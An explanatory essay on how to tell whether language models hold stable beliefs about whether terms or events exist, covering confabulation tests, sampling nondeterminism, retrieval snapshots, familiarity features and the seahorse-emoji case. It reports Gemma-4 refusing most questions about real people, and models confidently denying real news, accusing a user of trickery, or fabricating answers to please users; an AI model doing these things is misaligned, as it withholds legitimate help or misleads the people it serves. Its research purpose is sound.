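The added sentences would be hard to write for existence questions. Even a sentence that sounds neutral, such as "Engineers have named many kinds of circuit," makes it slightly more plausible that "pericline circuit" is one of them. A sentence about an unrelated subject would be safer.

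### Semantic illusions and confabulations

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. They accept the question's false presupposition instead of using what they know. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a kind of error in language models.

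One test starts with a question the model has answered wrongly. Researchers repeat the question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings but no added hints, and then classify the error.

- It is a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer at least once.
- It is a confabulation if the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty.
- It counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never gives the right answer but does express doubt at least once.

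Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for wrong answers that change for irrelevant reasons, while Kim and colleagues used it for errors that no rewording corrects.

The test is based on the idea that a right answer shows that the model can reach the information. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model can't reach the information. In practice, the labels from about ten paraphrases already agreed well with those from all 30 (0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

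Kim and colleagues ran the test on two small models, using open-ended factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the instructions also invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So in many of the cases where the models confabulated, they would express uncertainty if the instructions allowed it.

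The semantic illusions give some support to the view that a model has a stable belief that it misreports, but less than the name suggests. In a typical case, the models answered only about four or five of the 30 paraphrases correctly. A person who said "Noah" that rarely would not seem to have known the answer all along. Still, the labels separate errors that behave differently. One group of correction methods, which used only the original question, fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions that they detected and 4% of the confabulations.

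### Why the test fails for yes/no questions

One right answer is good evidence when a question has thousands of possible answers. A model that names the right year or the right EP has probably not done so by luck. When the only answers are yes and no, luck is enough. Suppose that a model has no information about a term and in effect flips a coin each time. The chance that it is right at least once in ten rewordings is

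1 − (1/2)^10 = 1023/1024,

or about 99.9%. The test would label nearly all of its errors as semantic illusions and conclude that it could reach the answer. The label would also be stable after ten paraphrases, so checking for stability wouldn't reveal the problem.

Even a model that calls an invented term real 90% of the time has a 65% chance of saying it isn't real at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. Multiple-choice questions make a correct answer by chance only slightly less likely. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

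Counting the right answers would help, because a model guessing at random gets nine or more out of ten right only about 1% of the time. But a model that says no to everything would get all ten right for any invented term, so the test also needs real terms, including obscure ones. Half the rewordings should reverse the question, for example by asking "Is it made up?", so that a model that always gives the same word gets only five out of ten right. Researchers would also have to decide how to score "I don't recognise that term". Kim and colleagues would class it as uncertainty, while Jung and Gonen count it as a success.

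With those changes, the spread of scores across many terms would help show whether a model was guessing or had settled views. A model that guessed at random would mostly score between three and seven out of ten. A model with a settled view about each term would score close to ten when it was right and close to zero when it was wrong, so a very low score on a term would be good evidence of a stable but mistaken belief.

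## Whether the change came from sampling or from retrieval

A model can also reverse itself when the wording of the question stays the same. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about the raid a few hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." The Tow Center for Digital Journalism sent ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly.

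*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, argues that outdated training data can't explain both answers. The training data for Wired's version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days. The article attributes the contradiction to inconsistent decisions about when to search. This is an inference from the answers, because AI companies don't disclose how their products make those decisions.

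If CJR is right, the same model gave both answers and only its input changed. A person who missed the news on Saturday and read a newspaper on Monday would also change their answer, and nobody would conclude that they had no beliefs about Venezuela. A reversal is evidence about a model's beliefs only if the model itself caused it, so one must first rule out other causes.

### Sampling and rounding

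Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, sets out a protocol for asking models the same question many times. It divides the variance in their answers into parts:

total = sampling + wording + choice of model + version and date + interactions between these.

Repeating a prompt averages out only the sampling part.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation that comes from sampling, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1.

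A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes. The server does this for many users' requests at once, in a batch. Each processor core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. That changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

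Repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. For ordinary use of language models, Thinking Machines therefore reject a more common explanation, that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

They tested the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

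Queens is part of New York City, so the replies didn't contradict each other at the point where they first differed. Counting distinct replies makes a model look much less consistent than it is.

Rounding errors are also tiny, so at temperature zero they can flip a one-word answer only if "Yes" and "No" have almost the same probability. A flip of this kind would be evidence that the model barely favoured either word. That inference fails if the model reasons before it answers, because a small difference near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion. By the end, the model may give its answer a probability close to 1.

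### Hidden instructions, memory and updates

Chatbots usually receive instructions that their users can't see, and these can change the answer to an existence question. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its knowledge stopped in an earlier year. When the prompt sets the cutoff to 2018, the expected answer to what "deepfake" means changes from a definition to "No clear definition". Someone who couldn't see that instruction might think the model had never come across the word.

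*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that instructions can also leak facts newer than the training data. It adds that published cutoff dates are unreliable, because a model's real cutoff may be up to a few months later than the stated one. So a model can sometimes have information about an event that happened after its stated cutoff.

A memory feature works in a similar way. If a chatbot has saved a note that the user likes to test it with invented words, it may be more sceptical about the next strange term, even in a session that looks new to the user.

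Developers also update their models. Żatuchin points out that, without announcing a new version, a provider can change how it batches requests, how precisely it stores the model's numbers, or which safety filters it applies. These changes look like random noise unless researchers compare answers from different dates. They can do this by splitting the answers into an early half and a late half and testing whether the two differ. They can avoid the problem by running an open model on their own computers.

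### Changed search results

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues compared Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (September 2025). They set the temperature to zero and repeated questions that could be answered yes, no or neither. Up to 27% of the answers changed after five minutes, and up to 28% after 24 hours. Both figures are maxima, so we can't simply subtract one from the other, but they suggest that a day of changes to the web added little to the variation already present after five minutes.

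The sources change a lot over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches two months apart, only 18% of the web pages used by Google's AI Overviews appeared both times, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

A larger test also found that the visible sources leave much of the variation unexplained. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries, without logging in, which should have kept saved memories out of the answers. The prompts asked for lists, such as three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. Two answers to the same request had different first items 32% of the time, and answers collected further apart were no less similar.

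The similarity score for two lists is 1 when they are identical. Pairs of ChatGPT answers averaged 0.73. Pairs that came from the same search query and cited the same websites averaged 0.82, still well short of 1. But the queries and citations are only a partial record of the text the model received, so some of the remaining difference may come from retrieval.

Retrieval can also make a model more sensitive to wording. Ganesh and colleagues' work on prompt multiplicity showed that reordering the options changes many answers. They also found that paraphrasing a question can change which documents the system fetches, and that the documents changed most often for questions with inconsistent answers. So a retrieval system may contradict itself across two phrasings even if the model would have answered both the same way without retrieval.

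When a name appears in very few documents, as bixonimania once did, a handful of pages can determine the answer. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that both fake preprints about it have since been taken down, and a search for the name now finds news stories about the hoax. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore have switched from saying the disease exists to saying it doesn't without any change to the model.

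### Things newer than the training data

Models have denied several recent facts, including Maduro's capture. In Kirsten and colleagues' test, GPT-4o could choose whether to search. It answered 249 questions about capital cities without searching and got them all right. But when the researchers entered "ricky hatton cause of death" shortly after the boxer died, it again relied on what it had learned and wrongly reported that he was alive.

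Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a similar case. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3, whose training data ran only through 2024, without an internet connection. The model insisted that the year was not 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once it had access to live information, it accepted the date and apologised.

These denials are more confident than the evidence allows. A model whose data ends in September 2024 would have no record of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid happened. Without a search, it should have answered that it could neither confirm nor rule out the raid. Perplexity's answer to Wired mentioned that its information dated from late 2025 but also suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. The company told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted less computing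 power to it.

A denial like this could still reflect a real credence. Judging by what people had written up to 2024, the capture of a sitting president by US forces was very unlikely, so a low credence would have been reasonable. Or the model may habitually reject dramatic claims it doesn't recognise. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could turn search off and ask about real and invented events from after the cutoff, some dramatic and some dull. A model with reasonable credences should be much less sceptical about the dull ones, such as a routine election or a new phone.

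### The Snapshot Compatibility Audit

To find out whether new documents have changed a system's answers, it isn't enough to compare one answer from before with one from after, because the two might have differed anyway. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, proposes a correction called the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. Each snapshot answers every question at least twice. The audit then calculates

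excess = disagreement between snapshots − disagreement between repeats within a snapshot.

In more detail, let *k* be 1 if two answers to a question mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. With answers *L*₁ and *L*₂ from the old snapshot and *H*₁ and *H*₂ from the new one,

*w* = ½ [*k*(*L*₁, *L*₂) + *k*(*H*₁, *H*₂)]

is the agreement within snapshots, and

*c* = ¼ [*k*(*L*₁, *H*₁) + *k*(*L*₁, *H*₂) + *k*(*L*₂, *H*₁) + *k*(*L*₂, *H*₂)]

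is the agreement between them. The excess is the average of *w* − *c* over all the questions.

Ning tested this in August 2026 on 400 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries. The model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), the prompt and the search method stayed the same. The old snapshot covered one of seven parts of a large collection of web pages, and the new one covered all seven. The model received the top eight documents in both cases. It answered each question twice from the same documents, so the repeats measured only the variation in the model's own answers.

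Answers from different snapshots disagreed 21.125% of the time, but repeated answers from the same snapshot did so 10.875% of the time. The difference is 10.25 percentage points, so about half of the apparent effect of the new documents was ordinary variation. When Ning counted any difference in wording as a disagreement, ordinary variation accounted for even more of the apparent effect, because answers disagreed 81.2% of the time between snapshots and 74.8% between repeats, a difference of 6.4 points.

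Most of the 10.25-point excess came from 40 questions with what Ning calls stable flips. On these, the two old answers agreed with each other, and so did the two new answers, but the old answers disagreed with the new ones. For instance, when asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system said *Devastator* both times with the smaller collection and *Executor* both times with the larger one. An excess of this size could also have come from small shifts on many questions, so it doesn't by itself mean that 10.25% of the answers changed.

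Luck might account for some of the 40 flips, but not all of them. If the new documents had made no difference, the chance of a stable flip on any question would be at most a quarter of the chance that two repeats disagree. Two repeats disagreed 10.875% of the time, so the limit is about 2.7%, or 11 questions out of 400.

Accuracy hardly moved. Comparing old answers with new ones gave 800 pairs, two for each question. In 46 pairs the old answer matched the reference answer and the new one didn't, and in 34 pairs it was the other way round. The net loss was 12 out of 800, or 1.5 points, which hides 80 changes. In another 155 pairs, the answers differed in meaning but neither matched the reference, so they had no effect on the score at all. For 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched. (Some of those answers may have been right, because a long answer that contains the reference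 doesn't count as a match.)

Existence questions have only two answers, so every flip between yes and no makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, and these changes can cancel out. If a new index makes a model accept ten invented terms and ten obscure real ones that it used to reject, its accuracy stays the same.

The effect was smaller on a second benchmark, TriviaQA, where the excess was about 2.1 points and 5 of 200 questions had stable flips. Another DeepSeek model had an excess of 8.75 points on 100 of the original questions. Ning tested only one way of enlarging one collection, and language models judged whether answers meant the same thing, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. On the 400 questions, answers from the two snapshots agreed 79% of the time, even though the old and new sets of eight documents had only about 1.2 documents in common on average.

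### A yes/no example

Suppose that a model says a term exists with probability 0.9 under one index and 0.2 under another. Two answers from different indexes disagree if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Repeats disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 under the first index and 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 under the second. The average is 0.25, so the excess is 0.74 − 0.25 = 0.49.

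If the probability of a yes is instead 0.5 under both indexes, answers from different indexes disagree half the time, but so do repeated answers from the same index, so the excess is zero. Someone who asked once in March and once in June could get a yes and then a no in either example. The new documents are a likely cause of the change in the first example but had no effect in the second.

For yes/no questions, the formula simplifies. If the probabilities of yes are *p* and *q*, then

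excess = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)².

| Yes, old index | Yes, new index | Between indexes | Between repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Squaring the difference can make a moderate change look negligible. In the middle row, the model has gone from nearly always answering yes to answering no 40% of the time, but the excess is only 0.09. It is better to report the two yes rates as well.

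The excess also reflects everything else that differs between the snapshots. If the developer updated both the model and the index between March and June, the audit can't separate their effects. One could save the documents from March and give them to the June model. If the instructions and settings are also the same, any remaining excess comes from the model or how the provider runs it.

### How many repeats are enough

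Each snapshot needs at least two repeats, because a single run can't show whether the answer varies within that snapshot. Two were enough for Ning because the result averages over 400 questions, but they are nearly useless for a single existence question. A model that answers yes or no at random, whichever index it uses, has a 1 in 8 chance of producing a stable flip with two repeats per snapshot. With ten, the chance is less than 1 in 500,000.

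The number of sessions needed depends on the size of the change. If the true yes rates are 0.9 and 0.2, ten sessions under each index will usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 0.6 and 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 400 sessions under each index. For an estimate of a single yes rate, the margin of error is up to 20 percentage points either way with 25 sessions and up to 10 with 100.

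Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found the same pattern in real products. When one item came first at least 40 percentage points more often than its nearest rival, eight runs almost always identified it. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leading item only about half the time, and 25 runs only about 60% of the time. For a yes/no question, a 40-point gap means the model gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%.

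Żatuchin recommends running a small pilot first. If the true averages for different questions have variance *B*, and repeated answers to the same question have variance *R*, the reliability of an average over *n* runs is

*G* = *B* / (*B* + *R*/*n*).

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 therefore takes *n* = 4*R*/*B* runs. In data on 250 different questions about brands, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew that recommendation because some of the results behind it came from synthetic data. The remaining evidence is all about brand recommendations, and a company Żatuchin is affiliated with sells a product that uses the protocol. But the formula is standard and explains why a study of hundreds of terms needs few repeats per term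 while a claim about one term needs many.

Each repeat should run in a fresh session, because answers can shift within a long conversation. Alternating between the snapshots also helps, so that a change on the server affects both.

### Does a searched answer express a belief?

When ChatGPT said on 5 January that the United States had captured Maduro, it may have been only reporting what it had found, without believing it. A court interpreter similarly says "I saw him take the money" without believing it, and would say the opposite if the witness did. ChatGPT's answer depended on the search, and the same model might have denied the capture again in a new session without search.

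*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some experimental support for this view. Sutradhar and Roger put false statements into the hidden instructions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. When the unmodified model went along with a statement like this, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it presented the false statement as its own knowledge in only 9% of responses.

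They also used a technique called a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were more prominent when the instructions contained a false statement than when they did not. So the model could repeat a claim while its activations still represented it as false.

But people get most of their beliefs about distant events from reports. Someone who says "I read that they captured Maduro" normally believes it, and naming the newspaper doesn't change that. Developers also train many assistants to cite their sources, so a citation may be only a matter of style. Sutradhar and Roger's lens results are for false statements, many of which contradicted what the model had learned. A true report about something after the cutoff needn't conflict with anything the model has learned, so there is less reason to expect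 the model's activations to mark it as false.

Training can also change how a model treats what it reads. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen on documents about thousands of false statements, with each document's statement included in the instructions. After training on 10,000 statements, the model presented new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of responses to simple questions, and its activations no longer marked them as false. It still attributed statements to the prompt more often when they concerned events after its training cutoff, and it gave way under challenge more easily than models trained directly on a single statement. The difference between adopting what is in the context and merely repeating it therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

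A follow-up question in the same conversation would help show whether ChatGPT believed the report of the capture or was only relaying it. Suppose it confirmed the capture and was then asked to plan an imaginary state visit to Caracas. If it named Maduro as host, it was only relaying the news. If it took the capture into account without a reminder, and trusted a news agency more than an anonymous post, it would at least be treating the report as a person treats something they have learned. Under the working definition, that would count as a belief for as long as the conversation lasted.

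Either way, the reversal alone is poor evidence that the model lacks beliefs. A model with consistent beliefs can give the capture a low probability before a search and a high one after it, as a sensible person would. A reversal needs explaining only when the model had the same evidence both times.

An answer given without search is the better guide to what the model learned in training, but it isn't necessarily the model's own view, because it can be just as hasty as ChatGPT's first answer about Maduro. In Ning's experiment, the model also answered without any documents, and for 29 of the 40 stable flips it gave the same answer both times. That answer agreed with only the old snapshot in 11 cases, with only the new one in 10, and with neither in 8. The documents didn't reliably improve the model's answers, since its accuracy was slightly higher without them.

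## Whether the model registers that it does not know a thing

Researchers have found a familiarity signal in several models, meaning internal activity that distinguishes names the model has met often from names it has not. Suppose someone asks a model about a pericline circuit with search switched off, and random sampling doesn't account for its changing answers. The signal might still be the same each time before the model starts to answer, which would mean that the model consistently registers how familiar the name is. But a model can fail to recognise a name without concluding that nothing has that name.

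### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can look for such signals with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained on a model's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many patterns at once. The patterns, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment.

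In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to unfamiliar names. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They discarded the names in between and searched for features that were active almost exclusively on one group.

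Some features distinguished known names from unknown ones for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another was active on the correct versions. The clearest features were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect answers by steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs. They asked 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma 2 chatbot declined to answer nearly all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could lead the model to make things up. For example, the chatbot normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature.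 The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These features came from the base model, before Google trained it as a chatbot. Google later trained the chatbot to decline some questions, and the same features control those refusals. So the base model seems to have already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, and the later training connected that distinction to refusing. The "unknown" feature is therefore unlikely to represent only the decision to refuse.

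### Declining as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and apologised instead of answering. A group of "can't answer" features drove the apology. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball".

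The researchers checked this by strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. Claude then named sports seemingly at random, including chess. Their account is incomplete, though. Strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity.

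The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

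Something similar could happen with invented terms. A model's training data contains a lot about circuits, so the word "circuit" might partly suppress the "can't answer" features even though "pericline circuit" is new to the model. Nobody has traced this for the terms in PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's test. Such suppression would explain why a model explains a term that wasn't in its training data, but not why the same model expresses doubt about the term when asked about it directly. The term is the same in both questions, so the difference has to come from the rest of the prompt.

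### Twelve models and 1,440 Polish names

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into two groups, but people's familiarity with names comes in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether models' familiarity does too. His dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views. It also has 240 invented names that follow the rules of Polish and break into about as many tokens as the real ones.

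He asked twelve models a one-sentence question about each name, such as "Who is X?", and recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. He then trained probes on these activations to separate real names from invented ones. In the largest model of each family, the probe rated a random real name above a random invented one 86–93% of the time.

Spelling accounts for some of this. A classifier that saw only the letters of the names reached 79%. The probes did better, so the activations carried more information than the spelling, but the probes may have partly detected that invented names look slightly wrong.

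The signal was stronger for better-known names in only some of the models. Brzezinka measured how closely the probe's score followed page views among the real names, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Bielik, a family of models built for Polish, scored between 0.35 and 0.57. PLLuM models, which started as models for other languages and were then trained further on Polish text, scored between 0.28 and 0.36. No Gemma-4 or Qwen3 model scored above 0.11. In those models, the probe could separate real names from invented ones, but it scored a minor Polish writer about as high as a famous one.

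Size didn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 barely improved between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Exposure to Polish text seems to matter more. Mistral-NeMo, the base model for the largest PLLuM, scored 0.10 before the extra training and 0.28 after it.

Bielik's accuracy, like its signal, rose with how often a name was viewed. Its largest model was right 6% of the time about the least viewed names and 68% of the time about the most viewed. The largest Qwen3 model was right only 16% of the time even about the most viewed names, although its probe separated real names from invented ones well. A model can therefore register that it has encountered a name and still answer most questions about it incorrectly.

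Asking repeatedly is a poor substitute for these measurements, because it could miss a difference between real and invented names that the activations contain. Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and calculated their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. For Gemma-4 and Qwen3, entropy separated invented names from real ones slightly worse than chance. It predicted which answers about real names were wrong better than chance, as one would expect of a measure of unstable answers.

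### The same familiarity with different answers

The familiarity signal is fairly stable when the question's wording changes from Polish to English. Brzezinka tested six Bielik and Gemma-4 models on questions that kept the Polish names but replaced "Kim jest" with "Who is". A probe he trained on the Polish questions kept at least 96% of its accuracy on the English ones. On names the probe hadn't seen in training, it kept 98–100% of its accuracy for Bielik but only 74–93% for Gemma-4.

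A model may not act on this signal. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined to answer, although the probes show that they distinguished the invented names from the real ones. The largest model in each family gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names.

Gemma-4 sometimes declined to answer, but not in proportion to how unfamiliar the names were to it. It refused 52–64% of questions about real people and 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka takes this to be a policy of caution about biographies. The model could therefore refuse to answer a question about an obscure musician but answer one about an equally unfamiliar town.

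He then steered Gemma-4-12B with a familiarity direction, which he computed at layer 30 by subtracting the average activations for unfamiliar athletes from the average for well-known ones. He added or subtracted this direction while the model wrote. The table shows how often the model refused, with 42 names in each row.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards "unfamiliar" | Towards "familiar" |
|---|---|---|---|
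| Well-known | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | not reported | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | not reported | 0% |

Across the two unfamiliar groups combined, steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up biographies. Steering in random directions at the same strength never produced a refusal and turned the output into nonsense.

These results show that the familiarity direction can control Gemma-4's refusals, but not that it normally does. Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and he applied it both while the model read the question and at every word of its answer. He steered only one model, because no other model family refused anything.

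A second direction gives more direct evidence that the model's answer can change while its familiarity signal stays the same. At layer 44, Brzezinka found a direction for refusal that was nearly unrelated to the familiarity direction. Pushing against it cut refusals on unfamiliar names from 73% to 36%. This push couldn't have changed the familiarity signal for the question, because that signal is at layer 30, which activations pass through before they reach layer 44.

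Whether a model declines to answer or invents something can also depend on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with questions about made-up subjects, such as which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to and who runs the company Dalete Systems. The models invented answers more often for some relations between subject and answer than for others.

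Lu and colleagues measured how well a single formula could turn a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The formula multiplies the numbers in the subject's representation by a fixed table of weights and adds a constant. It works well for some relations, such as the country a landmark is in, and less well for others, such as the chief executive of a company. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often where the formula worked better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84, possibly because a general formula gives a plausible answer for any subject, even one that was not in the model's training data.

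The result is only a correlation, and relations differ in how many answers are plausible. A model has far fewer options when naming a country than when naming an executive. Still, the subjects were equally made up for every relation, so the fact that they were unknown can't by itself explain why the models invented some facts about them and declined to give others. Lu and colleagues didn't ask for definitions, but a similar difference might help explain why some models in PhantomBench would define a term but wouldn't give a date for it.

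To test Gemini's reversals directly, researchers would compare the familiarity signal for "pericline circuit" in "Does it exist?" and in "What does it mean?" Outsiders can't read Gemini's activations, but they could run the test on the open models in PhantomBench that show the same gap. If the signal is the same in both questions, the models are responding differently to the same degree of unfamiliarity. If it is higher when the question asks for a meaning, the wording has made the name seem more familiar, which would fit the view that asking for a definition raises the model's credence that the thing exists.

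### Why training can favour a guess

A developer who wants a model to decline when it doesn't recognise a name has to reward it for declining. The scoring in the earlier example, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, doesn't do this if "I don't know" also earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats declining however small *p* is. Any benchmark that reports only the share of right answers scores models this way.

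Subtracting points for errors changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess earns

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a cost of 3 points, a model should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right.

Scoring could also teach a model to treat the same unfamiliar term differently in different questions. Suppose the definition questions in training come from glossaries, where every term is real, while many of the direct questions about existence concern hoaxes and myths. The model would then sometimes earn a point for defining a strange term and never for doubting it, but would often earn one for doubt when asked directly whether something exists. A model trained this way would behave much as Gemini does, even if the term were equally unfamiliar to it in both questions. This is speculation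 about Gemini, since Google hasn't disclosed such details of its training.

Developers train models to decline to answer some questions. Google reported, in a passage quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, that training Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals improved its factuality scores. But how widely a model learns to decline depends on its examples, and Gemma-4's readiness to describe obscure cities may come from a gap in that training.

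### The seahorse emoji

Familiar names can cause trouble too. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a hobby project, the case became popular after an X user posted a screenshot on 6 September 2025 of GPT-5 failing to accept that the emoji doesn't exist.

The replies are odd because the model keeps reversing itself. In *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, an article on the German technology site heise, GPT-5 wrote "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all" among a string of emoji of other animals. It eventually found the right answer and suggested combining other emoji. In a reply on the site of Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, a model gave U+1F9AB, the code for the beaver emoji, as its final answer.

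In her post *llms and the seahorse emoji*, the independent AI researcher Theia Vogel offers two reasons why a model might say that a seahorse emoji exists. One is that the training data includes writing by people who misremember seeing it. The other is that the model may have generalised from the many other sea creatures that do have an emoji, as people may have done too. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

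Vogel also looked inside a model using the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers, to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. In Spicker's account of Vogel's findings (*The Model Has No Seahorse*, 2026), the model's late layers build a representation that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji".

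When a model combines "horse" and "emoji" in its internal representation, the result closely matches an output that exists, and the model writes it. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation of why this fails for a seahorse. The final step compares the representation with the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and none of them stands for a seahorse emoji. The model still has to write something, so it writes a near match, such as a horse or tropical fish emoji.

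The wrong emoji is then part of the context, so the model can register that it has written a horse and not a seahorse. It corrects itself and tries again, with the same result. Futurism attributed GPT-5's replies to a willingness to bend the truth to satisfy the user. That might explain why a model first says the emoji exists, but it doesn't explain why the model then produces one wrong animal after another.

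GPT-5 failed to write a seahorse emoji, but it was also wrong about a fact, because it said that Unicode contains one. Spicker understates the error by arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that only its output fails. Representing "seahorse emoji" is not itself a mistake, since a person can picture one while knowing that it doesn't exist. The logit lens explains why the model can't write the emoji, but not why it says there is one.

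Some reversals within a reply are reasonable. If the model tries to write the seahorse emoji and produces a horse, it has a new reason to doubt that the emoji exists. Other reversals happen without such a reason. In an exchange that one user posted online, Claude 4 failed twice to produce the emoji and concluded that there probably wasn't one. When the user asked whether it was sure, it replied that there was one and produced a wave.

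Reports differ on how often models get the answer right. Spicker wrote in March 2026 that they almost never answer that the emoji doesn't exist, but heise got straightforward, correct answers from both Gemini and Meta AI. Gemini's answer also mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit and the fact that AI models hallucinate the emoji. Its correct answer therefore probably came from text about other models' mistakes, much as some chatbots corrected themselves about bixonimania after the press had covered the hoax. It isn't evidence that Gemini can detect a missing emoji that nobody has written about.

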